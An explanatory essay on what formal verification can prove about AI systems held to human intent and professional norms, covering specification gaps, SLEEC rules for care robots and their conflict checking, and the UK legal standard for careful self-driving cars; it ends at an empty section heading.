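# What formal verification can establish about AI systems held to human intent and professional standards

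## What does formal verification prove, and what makes a target fuzzy?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or exhaustive search by computer, to establish that a system has a stated property. Chip designers rely on it routinely. A well-known software example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites it as a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Formal verification appeals to people who worry about AI because a proof covers every situation the mathematics represents, while a test tries only some of the situations a system may meet.

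The difficulty lies in stating the property. A hospital wants an AI assistant to show good clinical judgement, and a user wants one to stay within what she meant. These are normative targets, which describe what a system ought to do according to an intention, a professional standard, a law or an ethical norm. Verifiers cannot take a normative target as input. They require a formal specification, which is a property written in a language exact enough that each modelled behaviour either satisfies it or does not (or, in some languages, satisfies it to a definite degree). Someone has to write the formal specification based on the normative target.

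### The three parts of a proof claim

Suppose a hospital runs an AI triage assistant that watches the messages and vital signs of waiting patients, under the instruction "escalate promptly when a patient may be in serious danger". An engineer might write this as

G(danger → F≤10 min escalate)

The notation comes from temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how things change over time. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤10 min means "now or at some moment in the next ten minutes". The whole formula means that at every moment, if the patient is in danger, then an escalation happens now or within the next ten minutes.

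The engineer has made three choices on the way, and none of them is visible in the formula.

- **What counts as danger.** The instruction had "may be in serious danger"; the formula has a symbol that is true or false. It could stand for the patient's real condition, which the assistant cannot see, or for something in the record, such as a warning score above a threshold, which it can.
- **What escalating is.** A page sent, a page received and a doctor at the bedside are different things. It also matters whether "escalate" names an event or a lasting state. If it is true only at the instant when a page arrives, then an hour of danger requires a fresh page at least every ten minutes, because the formula applies anew at each moment of danger, and a page that arrived one minute before the danger began counts for nothing. If it stays true once a doctor knows, both oddities disappear.
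- **Why ten minutes.** Nobody can extract the number ten from the word "promptly".

The formula is only one part of a claim that something has been proved. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) list the inputs of a typical verification: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and the property Φ. The claim is S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, which reads "S, running in E, satisfies Φ". In the hospital, S is the assistant's procedure and Φ is the formula. E is the world model, which describes everything the assistant deals with, such as how patients deteriorate, how fast nurses answer, and how long a page takes. Writing E down separately makes the assumptions about the environment explicit, as Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* (2020).

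In older uses of formal verification, E was easy to model. A device driver has a well-defined interface, and Seshia and colleagues point out that engineers can usually let the environment do almost anything at that interface, including things that never happen in practice. A proof that holds under such a permissive model is safer because it covers more behavior than the driver will actually face. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables, and a model permissive enough to cover everything would produce too many spurious failures to be useful. They suggest looking for a set of assumptions that is sufficient to prove Φ and that the system can monitor while it runs, but they report success with this only in simple cases.

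### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Most formal verification uses three families of tools, and a simplified version of the triage assistant can show how they differ. This version checks each patient's data every four minutes. If it finds danger, it asks a nurse to confirm, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then pages a doctor whether or not the nurse has answered. The page takes up to two minutes to arrive, and its arrival counts as escalation.

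A model checker treats the system and its environment as one machine that moves from state to state. Here a state would record whether the patient is in danger, for how long, and what the assistant is doing about it. The checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible step until it finds no new states or finds a run that breaks the formula. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) describes the usual inputs as nondeterministic automata, machines that may have several possible next steps, so that they cover all the behaviours of the system and its environment. In the toy case, the search finds a run in which danger begins just after a check, the nurse says nothing, the page is slow, and the doctor hears at minute eleven. Such a run is called a counterexample, and it is often more useful to an engineer than a bare "no" because it shows the failure step by step.

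An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions together. The engineer writes conditions that describe a violation: the wait for the next check is at most 4 minutes, the wait for the nurse is at most 5, the delivery time is at most 2, and their sum is greater than 10. The solver returns 4, 5 and 2, which shows that a violation is possible. If the hospital cuts the maximum wait for the nurse to 4 minutes, the sum cannot exceed 10. The solver then finds that no such values exist, which proves that a violation is impossible within these limits. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, credits such solvers with turning "a creative problem into a computational one", though people must often still supply intermediate steps.

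With a proof assistant, a person writes much of the argument and the software checks every inference. This allows more general theorems, such as that the formula holds for any number of patients and any three delays that add up to ten minutes or less. Writing these proofs takes a lot of labour. Wayne cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day, even with advanced SMT solvers. No tool can fully automate the work, because no algorithm can find a proof for every true property of every program.

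A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false of the model. This guarantee doesn't extend to the real system if the model is wrong. In Wayne's example, a programmer lets a prover assume that a + (b + c) always equals (a + b) + c. In C++ this fails near the largest number an integer can hold, where one way of grouping the sum gives an ordinary result and the other is undefined. The proof follows from the assumption, but the code is broken. *Sciduction* (2012) makes the same point about environments, where a wrong model lets bugs through. If a proof about the triage assistant assumes that the hospital's paging network works, the proof is still valid when the network is down, but the patient is left waiting.

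Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" more broadly, to include simulation methods that search for violations of a formal property with best-effort heuristics. These methods find real faults, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds, so the narrower sense is the one that matters for guarantees.

### Verification and validation

Under Wayne's precise definition, a list of integers is sorted in ascending order if, for any two positions i and j with i < j, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. This is incomplete as a specification for a sorting program, because a program that discards its input and returns an empty list always satisfies it. The specification's writer also wanted the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but did not write that down.

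Verification establishes that the model of a system satisfies the specification. Validation checks that the specification is what people wanted. A proof against a specification cannot validate it, because the proof takes the specification as given. The specification gap is the set of cases in which the specification and the normative target give different verdicts. A specification can be too permissive, accepting behaviour that the target forbids (as with the empty list), too strict, rejecting behaviour that the target allows (as with the page that arrived a minute early), or both.

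A proof of the triage formula would show that in every run the world model allows, whenever the danger symbol is true, a page arrives within ten minutes. This is useful because a month of trials could miss a rare coincidence of three slow steps.

The proof would not show that the symbol is true of the patients who are actually in danger. If "danger" means a score above a threshold, the theorem does not cover a patient with a normal score and a ruptured artery. It also would not show that a doctor comes or that ten minutes is soon enough. An assistant that paged a doctor about every patient every minute would satisfy the formula.

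People disagree about how much this matters in practice. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in the Communications of the ACM, calls specification the method's Achilles' heel and claims that errors are at least as common in specifications as in the programs written to meet them, though it gives no figures. Wayne is less pessimistic. He argues that customers may not know what they want, but they surely do not want crashes or security holes, and engineers can prove the absence of those while the other requirements are still under discussion. He adds that recent successes tend to come where the goal is easy to express mathematically, as with CompCert, a verified compiler whose specification amounts to "this will never miscompile".

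Both views are compatible with a pattern that Seshia and colleagues describe in driving. They think it is straightforward to specify that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object, but they consider it an open question how to specify the component that tells humans from other objects. The size of the problem therefore depends on the target. Targets are hard to formalise for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

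### Four sources of fuzziness

**Vague predicates.** A predicate is vague if it has borderline cases, on which competent speakers hesitate or differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to a method from cases that no inquiry could settle. Someone who cannot tell by looking whether a boy is obese can calculate his body mass index, but no inquiry will find the smallest number of grains that makes a heap. Triage has both kinds of borderline case. Another blood test may settle whether a patient is bleeding internally. Clinical data can show how fast such patients deteriorate, but not the exact minute after which treatment no longer counts as "promptly" given.

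The entry gives an almost exact parallel to the triage formula. "Noonish" is not a synonym of "within ten minutes of noon", and a pupil who thinks it is has not learned the word. The ten-minute limit is a precisification, one admissible way of making a vague term exact. On the encyclopedia's account, we judge precisifications by their simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with existing usage, not by whether they are true. So we should ask whether ten minutes is a good limit for "promptly", rather than whether it is what the word really means.

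If a page sent after some number of seconds is prompt, a page sent one second later is surely prompt too, and repeating that step enough times makes a page sent the next day prompt. This is the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Arbitrarily setting a sharp limit of ten minutes blocks the argument, but it treats pages at 9:59 and 10:01 as opposites, which no clinician would do. Some logics represent the borderline zone instead of setting a sharp limit.

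A predicate has **open texture** if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts settle whether it applies (Shapiro and Roberts, *Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019). The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945. He imagined a cat that grows to gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is still one. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules," he wrote, "open texture cannot." A later example is "mother", which was clear enough until technology allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

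"Escalate" could become unclear in the same way. When the hospital wrote its instruction, escalating meant reaching a human doctor. The hospital might later put a second automated system on the night desk, with authority to order tests. Neither the old instruction nor the most careful definition of "page" would settle whether paging that system counts as escalating.

Many philosophers exempt natural kinds such as gold from Waismann's thesis, arguing that science can discover what gold is (its atomic number) and so settle whether strange new samples count as gold. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate what a word means from what we can know. One can concede much of this here, because "escalate", "harm" and "consent" are not names of natural kinds.

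The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules and broadened it to include ordinary borderline cases. In his example, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars but leaves roller skates and toy cars in doubt. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he explains that such doubt arises because people who make rules in advance don't know what will happen and have only partly formed their aims. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than motorists' convenience, but had never considered whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Hart warns that fixing the meaning of "vehicle" beforehand would settle such questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

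A formal specification is a frozen rule in this sense. Hart thought fixed rules work well where a single feature nearly always outweighs the rest, as in the rule against killing, which needs only a few exceptions that people can name. They work badly for something like due care, where the law sets a general standard and courts decide afterwards what it required. An engineer who wants a proof before the system goes into service cannot rely on later rulings to define the standard.

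**Tacit intent.** Sometimes a rule's words are clear and the case is familiar, but the rule still gives the wrong answer because its author left something out. In his 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the ban was aimed at monuments. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008), Fuller took the case to show that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Readers can accept the example without accepting that broader claim.

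The sorting program that returns an empty list and the assistant that pages doctors about everyone both belong here. The hospital never wrote "and do not bother the doctors needlessly" because human nurses don't need to be told. The remedy is to ask people what they intend, which is harder than it sounds. Wayne takes the requirement "all messages are logged" and gives a partial list of what its author must still decide: whether each message is logged exactly once or at least once, what happens if the server fails halfway through, whether a message may later be removed, and how privacy law applies. Giving examples doesn't remove the need to ask. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy must still work out whether he has to use his left hand, move at the same speed, or put the hat under the seat.

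**Disagreement over what is right.** In the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), a farmer put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road. The law forbade using a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court reversed the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* notes that everyone involved knew the facts and spoke competent English. It does not record the magistrates' own reasons, but it reconstructs the dispute as a difference in how the two courts weighed two principles: that criminal laws should reach only what they unequivocally forbid, and that courts should serve Parliament's purpose, which was to protect the roads.

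Philosophers of law disagree about whether such a case has a right answer. Ronald Dworkin held that it almost always does, whereas Hart held that the law sometimes doesn't settle the matter and the judge has to choose. A specification that takes one side in a contested case may therefore be mistaken on Dworkin's view, while on Hart's it may be only one permissible choice, and the question becomes who had the authority to make it.

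Two experienced triage clinicians can agree on every fact about a patient and on the meaning of every word in the instruction, and still set different danger thresholds. They differ because one gives more weight to the patients a high threshold misses, and the other to the patients who wait while doctors answer false alarms. A better definition or a longer interview will not remove that difference. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees relative to a world model, and hold that the risk criteria in the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation.

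## How are professional and ethical norms turned into formal rules?

Before a verifier can check whether a machine follows a norm, people must state the norm in a form the verifier can process. The most developed method for doing this comes from a network of researchers centred on the universities of York and Toronto, who work with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process that starts from published principles and ends with a decision on whether to deploy the machine.

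The running example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The project team chose these tasks together with prospective users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

### From principle to rule

Stage 1 lists the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can perceive and what it can do. A capability can make a norm relevant, since a camera that detects falls also films the user at home. A norm can also require a capability. If the robot has a duty of care, for example, it needs a way to call a human. The formal language divides capabilities into events, which happen at an instant and have capitalised names (HumanOnFloor), and measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them (humanAssents).

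Stage 2 turns principles into rules. A group that should include ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users takes principles from sources such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, data-protection law or a professional code. For each principle, they choose a proxy, a concrete stand-in for it, and match the proxy to a capability. For ALMI, the principle is human autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent to a call for help, and the capability is the voice recognition that detects whether she assented. Assent has then replaced autonomy, and the recogniser's output has replaced assent, before anyone writes a rule. Either substitution can introduce an error, because a frightened user may agree to a call she does not want and the recogniser may mishear her.

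A rule has the form "when trigger then response", with an optional condition on the trigger and an optional deadline. The word "unless" introduces a defeater, which is a stated exception that switches off the ordinary response or replaces it. The three sample rules for ALMI are these:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied: RemindLater |
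| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents: no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

The numbers in these rules make vague norms precise, as the ten minutes does in the triage formula. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a software tool for writing such rules and includes one that gives an assistive robot five minutes to make a call after a smoke alarm.

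Stage 3 checks the rules against one another, stage 4 builds them into the robot, and stage 5 verifies that a model of the robot obeys them. If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. If revision does not help, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because a robot that would have broken the norms is not deployed.

### What "unless" commits a rule to

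The rules look like English, and in English "unless" does not fully settle what happens when the exception applies. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It also suggests that she does not attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add without contradiction that she may join remotely from there. They therefore interpret "A unless B" as meaning only "if not B, then A".

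An example is this rule for a robot that dresses patients: `when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen`. If the curtains are open, the exception lifts the duty to start dressing but doesn't forbid it, so a robot that dresses the patient in front of open curtains obeys the rule. A reader would take the exception as protection for the patient's privacy, but to forbid dressing with the curtains open, the author has to add `then not DressingStarted` after the exception.

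For this reason the fuller pattern is "unless … in which case …". With two exceptions it reads: if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂. Here the Cs are conditions and the Os are obligations. Troquard and colleagues translate it into ordinary propositional logic as

(C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂)

In one example, a nursing-home resident asks a robot to open the curtains (C₀). The robot does so by default. If she is undressed (C₁), it keeps them closed and explains why. If she is undressed and also highly distressed (C₂), it opens them.

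In this translation C₂ counts only when C₁ is also true. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, a single true exception is enough to displace the base response, and the outermost true one decides what replaces it. The curtain rule gives the same result under both readings, but other rules do not. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote rules for a robot that supervises exercise in a rehabilitation centre. When the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. Under the first exception, if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks on a screen how he is. If the exercise has given him physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

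Suppose a patient finishes every repetition and then feels a pain in his chest. The first exception does not apply, so under the nested translation, which De Sanctis and colleagues use, the robot never checks for physical problems and shows him the next exercise. Under the other reading, it alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately so that the robot could tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. But a physiotherapist who approved the English sentence could have been approving either version of the robot.

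### The smoke alarm and the unconscious patient

R2 and R3 can conflict. If the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, R3 forbids the call. The paper's table of rules gives the length of this prohibition as four minutes, but its discussion of the conflict gives three. This section uses four because that is the rule as written.

If a smoke alarm goes off *a* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minute *a* and minute *a* + 2. The robot cannot comply if the prohibition, which ends at minute 4, covers that whole interval. This happens when *a* + 2 ≤ 4, meaning the alarm comes within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues put the limit at three minutes, but an alarm at minute 3 gives the robot until minute 5, so it can call just after minute 4. A three-minute prohibition would not produce their figure either, because the rules would then clash only if the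 alarm came within one minute of the fall.

The repair shortens the prohibition to one minute. The robot has two minutes after the fall to call, so it can always wait out the prohibition and still call in time.

The rules can still conflict when the alarm sounds before the user falls. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the user falls at minute 1½, conscious and refusing help, before the robot has called. The repaired rule forbids a call until minute 2½, but R2 requires one by minute 2. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict, but one that uses the time R2 allows may not.

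The repair also weakens the prohibition, which was there to respect a refusal and now lasts a quarter as long, even on days with no smoke. The team could instead have kept the four minutes and made an exception for fire. That would have required a new measure for the presence of smoke, because exceptions in this language test measures and SmokeDetectorAlarm is an event. A checker can report that two rules conflict, but the people who wrote them must decide which should give way.

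The second fault in R3 is worse. Someone lying unconscious cannot assent, so "not humanAssents" is true of her and R3 forbids the robot to call an ambulance. Strictly, the prohibition ends after four minutes and a later call would break no rule, but nothing in R3 ever requires one. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, userResponsive, and restrict the exception to people who are responsive and do not assent. With both repairs the rule becomes R3':

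- **When** HumanOnFloor, **then** CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes.
- **Unless** the user is responsive and does not assent, **then** no CallEmergencySupport for 1 minute.

The robot checks whether the woman is responsive by asking if she is okay and using deep-learning perception to detect a reaction. This makes userResponsive a learned predicate, meaning its truth value comes from a trained model. If she is unconscious and the model misclassifies a groan as an answer, the robot applies R3' as if she were conscious and had refused.

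### Checking rules in pairs and all together

Two kinds of software check for such faults. The first compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that react to events, in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker called FDR then explores how the two processes behave together. It reports a conflict if no implementation could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

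FDR's output is hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example in which one rule orders an emergency call within two minutes of a fall and another forbids the call for two minutes when the emergency level is low. FDR returns a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of tocks, which mark the passage of time. Their tool passes this trace to a language model, which explains it in words and suggests repairs. They tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to fix four faulty rules. Both groups fixed all four with the language model and two of four without it. The comparison is rough because both groups did the assisted task first and the two tasks involved different robots. The score was the number of faults removed,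 so it doesn't show whether the experts would endorse the final rules.

The second kind of check takes the ruleset as a whole. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes N-Check, a method that translates the rules into FOL*, a first-order logic in which each occurrence of an event is an object with a time attached. The rule "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" becomes "for every request, there is an opening whose time is between 0 and 30 minutes after the request." A solver called LEGOS then either finds a set of events that satisfies the formulas or proves that none exists.

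Let L(R) be the set of all histories of events that the ruleset R permits, meaning those that break no rule in R.

| Fault | Definition |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | L(R) contains no history in which rule r is triggered |
| Situational conflict | Some history triggers r without having broken any rule so far, and every way of continuing it breaks one |
| Redundancy | Removing r leaves L(R) unchanged |
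| Over-restrictiveness | L(R) contains no history that shows a behaviour the experts want |
| Insufficiency | L(R) contains a history that shows a behaviour the experts have listed as a concern |

By these definitions, the alarm followed by a fall is a situational conflict, even after the repair. Rules are often over-restrictive because their time limits add up. Suppose one rule has the robot call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another has it leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if it is supposed to stay for half an hour. Redundancy may involve more than two rules, in which case comparing rules in pairs would miss it. For example, if the robot must signal as soon as someone asks for the curtains to be opened, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling, then a third rule that gives it 30 minutes from the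 request to open them adds nothing.

When the solver proves that no suitable history exists, N-Check traces the proof back to the clauses it used and highlights them, so that a lawyer can see which words caused the problem. When a history does exist, N-Check prints it. The test for situational conflicts looks only for a rule whose required response another rule already blocks. Every conflict it finds is real, but Feng and colleagues leave out conflicts that arise in other ways, so a clean result does not rule them out.

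### Nine systems, 233 requirements

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems, including a drone that looks for tree disease, a monitor for drivers' attention, ALMI, and DAISY, which guides patients through triage in an emergency department. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. For each system, one or two technical members worked with one to four others. They reviewed their rules by hand, then went through N-Check's findings in a single session. They wrote 233 requirements in total, and the software analysed each system's set in less than a minute.

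The total number of issues is uncertain. The abstract reports 62, but the counts by type add up to 68 genuine issues: 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 insufficiencies. The table of repairs covers 63, and Kolyakov and colleagues later put the number for the same 233 rules at 40. In the counts by type, more than half of the issues are insufficiencies, and each of the nine systems had at least one. There were no vacuous conflicts, probably because the rule writers' own manual review had already removed them, but that review missed the omissions. Most repairs (60%) added a rule.

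The situational conflicts would also have been hard to catch in the manual review. Each involved two or three rules and appeared only for particular values of two or three of the twenty or more measures describing the situation.

Insufficiency also produced the only false alarms, six in all. Some of these required discussion because they raised questions a solver could not determine, such as whether a system that lets patients disconnect their own health sensors is behaving badly.

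All the rule writers were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool, but acknowledge that the rule writers' feedback may be biased. The researchers had no control group, did not count the faults that N-Check missed, and did not ask patients or other outsiders whether the corrected rules were good. In a later experiment by Kolyakov and colleagues, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor used two versions of the tool. All four worked faster with the newer version, partly because it completes words as they type, but this does not show whether the rules were good.

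### From the ruleset to the robot

In stage 4, the rules label the training data, so that a fall with assent and a fall without it count as different situations. They also act as guardrails while the robot runs. The guardrails are separate from the rest of the software, so a hospital could change its consent policy without retraining the robot.

Details are easily lost at this step. Calinescu and colleagues summarise the guardrail for R3' as blocking an emergency call unless the user assents, except when something of higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. This is presumably shorthand, but a programmer who implemented it literally would omit the condition about responsiveness and again leave the unconscious patient without help. The priority for smoke alarms is also absent from the three rules that the checkers examined.

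Stage 5 verifies a model of the robot, drawn in a diagram language called RoboChart, against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design whose engineers let the robot finish its current task before it turns to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the tool returns a counterexample that ends like this:

HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients, tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport

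Each tock is a minute. Five of them separate the fall from the call, R3 allows four, and so the design fails.

The trace also raises a question about when assent is evaluated. The robot reads humanAssents just before it calls, five minutes after the fall, but in the logic of Feng and colleagues, such a condition takes its value at the trigger, before anyone has asked the user. The engineers therefore have to decide what humanAssents means when the user has not yet answered. Calinescu and colleagues list timing among their open problems, since consent may hold for days or weeks while a robot's decision cycle takes a fraction of a second.

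Another option is to correct the robot's behaviour while it runs, rather than prove anything about it. De Sanctis and colleagues run a separate program, the enforcer, alongside the robot in the rehabilitation centre. The enforcer turns the robot's sensor readings into conditions (26 °C or more counts as "the room is too warm"), determines which of nine rules apply, and sends the robot the resulting obligations. These override the robot's planned actions. Developers of language-model agents use similar checks for written policies.

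The evaluation used 750 test cases with random conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation in every one. It took 76 milliseconds on average, including the wireless link between the robot and the separate workstation that ran the enforcer. The rules accounted for less than two milliseconds of that. The tests could not reveal a misreading of the rules, because the expected answers came from the same reading that the enforcer implements. If a patient with chest pain had done all his repetitions, for example, the test would count it as a success when the robot showed him the next exercise. The test program also simulated the robot's perception, so the enforcer always received correct conditions.

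To validate the nine rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, but no clinicians or patients. All four accepted the rule that the robot withholds a patient's data if he has not consented, but they disagreed about the reason for it. Two thought it protected his autonomy, while another considered it simply a legal requirement. The disagreement did not affect the enforcer, which needed only the rule itself.

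### Two older lines of work

Formal reasoning about duties is much older than these tools. Deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where O(p) means that p ought to be the case. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed using such a logic to control robots, which would act only when they could prove an action permissible under a code that humans had chosen.

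Deontic logic has a well-known difficulty with duties that arise from breaking other duties. Suppose a carer ought to wake a patient for her meal and, if he fails to, ought to tell the nurse. The standard theory explains "ought" by what happens in ideal worlds, where he never fails, so it does little to explain his duty to tell the nurse. Logicians have proposed many repairs, but SLEEC rules avoid the problem by letting a rule include a fallback. For example, the rehabilitation robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert the nurse, and the duty to alert the nurse starts when the five minutes run out.

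Troquard and colleagues argue that classical logic is enough once experts have put their norms into the "unless" pattern, though they grant that specialised logics remain valuable for more complex norms. However, their translation represents "the robot ought to open the curtains" and "the robot ought not to open the curtains" as two unrelated variables, o and n, so a solver can make both true without reporting a conflict. Standard deontic logic excludes this with the axiom O(p) → ¬O(¬p). In the classical version, somebody has to add "not both o and n" by hand, as De Sanctis and colleagues do for opening and closing a door, and must remember to do so for every such pair.

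In the early 2000s, a European project called Protocure attempted something similar in medicine. It translated published medical protocols, including one for jaundice in newborn babies, into Asbru, a language for describing treatment plans over time. The researchers then used KIV, an interactive proof assistant, to prove properties of the plans. Asbru lets an author record a plan's aim as well as its instructions to the doctor, so one can check the plan against that aim. SLEEC rules have no close equivalent, although N-Check's lists of wanted and unwanted behaviours serve part of the same purpose. Translating the protocols also revealed ambiguities and gaps that their medical authors had not noticed.

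Of the nine N-Check systems, DAISY is closest to that work. It has 26 rules with 20 exceptions for the triage pathway, in which N-Check found five insufficiencies, one redundancy and one situational conflict.

### What a clean result proves

If a ruleset has no conflicts of any kind, a robot that has broken no rule so far can continue to obey them all, no matter which triggers occur or when. Without this property, no engineering could make the robot compliant. The property does not show whether this particular robot will obey the rules, which stage 5 addresses.

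The analysis also does not establish whether the rules are right. The solver treats CallEmergencySupport only as a name. Swapping it with RemindLater throughout R1 to R3 would not change any result about conflict or redundancy, even though the robot would then respond to a fire by setting a reminder. Only the tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness depend on any view of what is good, and they use only the views that somebody wrote down. An empty ruleset has no conflicts, redundancies or restrictions. It fails for insufficiency if the experts have listed at least one concern that the robot could bring about, but if they have listed none, it passes every test.

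R1 shows how ordinary such an omission can be. It has the robot issue RemindLater if the user is busy at mealtime, but none of the three rules specifies what must happen next. A robot could postpone lunch until the evening because the user is busy each time it checks, and still obey R1, even though the rule exists because people with cognitive impairments forget to eat. N-Check would find this at once if someone wrote "mealtime passes and nobody tells the user for three hours" on the list of concerns. Calinescu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say when a ruleset is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop looking for omissions.

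De Sanctis and colleagues build the same assumption into their definitions. They call a robot's state "ethics-respectful" when no rule is triggered, provided the ruleset is complete. If it is incomplete, they say, the robot may be in an ethically unacceptable state that cannot be corrected. The enforcer cannot distinguish between these two situations because no rule is triggered in either.

The repaired R3' has a fault of this kind too. If the user has hit her head but is awake and tells the robot that she is fine and wants no ambulance, R3' forbids a call for one minute and never requires one afterwards. A doctor would first ask whether she is in a fit state to refuse, since clinicians do not treat a confused patient's refusal as binding. R3' has no measure of whether she is fit to refuse, and checking the rules against one another would not reveal that it needs one.

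## What does a formal standard of careful driving prove?

Driving is a good example because people have turned a phrase in a statute into a formal specification and proved a theorem about it. The theorem concerns speeds and distances, so anyone can calculate how changing the specification would affect what happens on the road.

### The careful and competent driver

In Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise a car to drive itself with no human watching the road. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the car must be able to travel legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction, and safely, meaning "to an acceptably safe standard". The Secretary of State must explain how to judge this in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent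 human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the same phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

The minister cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran from June to 9 September, contains a draft. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final text to reach Parliament in 2027. In October the trade body techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department had yet to analyse the responses.

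The draft has ten principles. One has vehicles adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins", and another has them take "timely and contextually appropriate action" against hazards. Neither includes a number. The department had earlier asked what careful and competent driving is, and it reports that people listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking, but no clear definition emerged. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a sharper definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition is precise enough to use, but whoever runs admissions to the programme would set the standard.

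Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined because it expects early deployments to be too small to give statistically significant results. Collision figures would also be available only after the minister had authorised the car. techUK supports the department's choice but wants further guidance on how to apply the principles. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that a duty to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists looks weaker than the standard it is meant to spell out.

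### Turning a duty of care into rules

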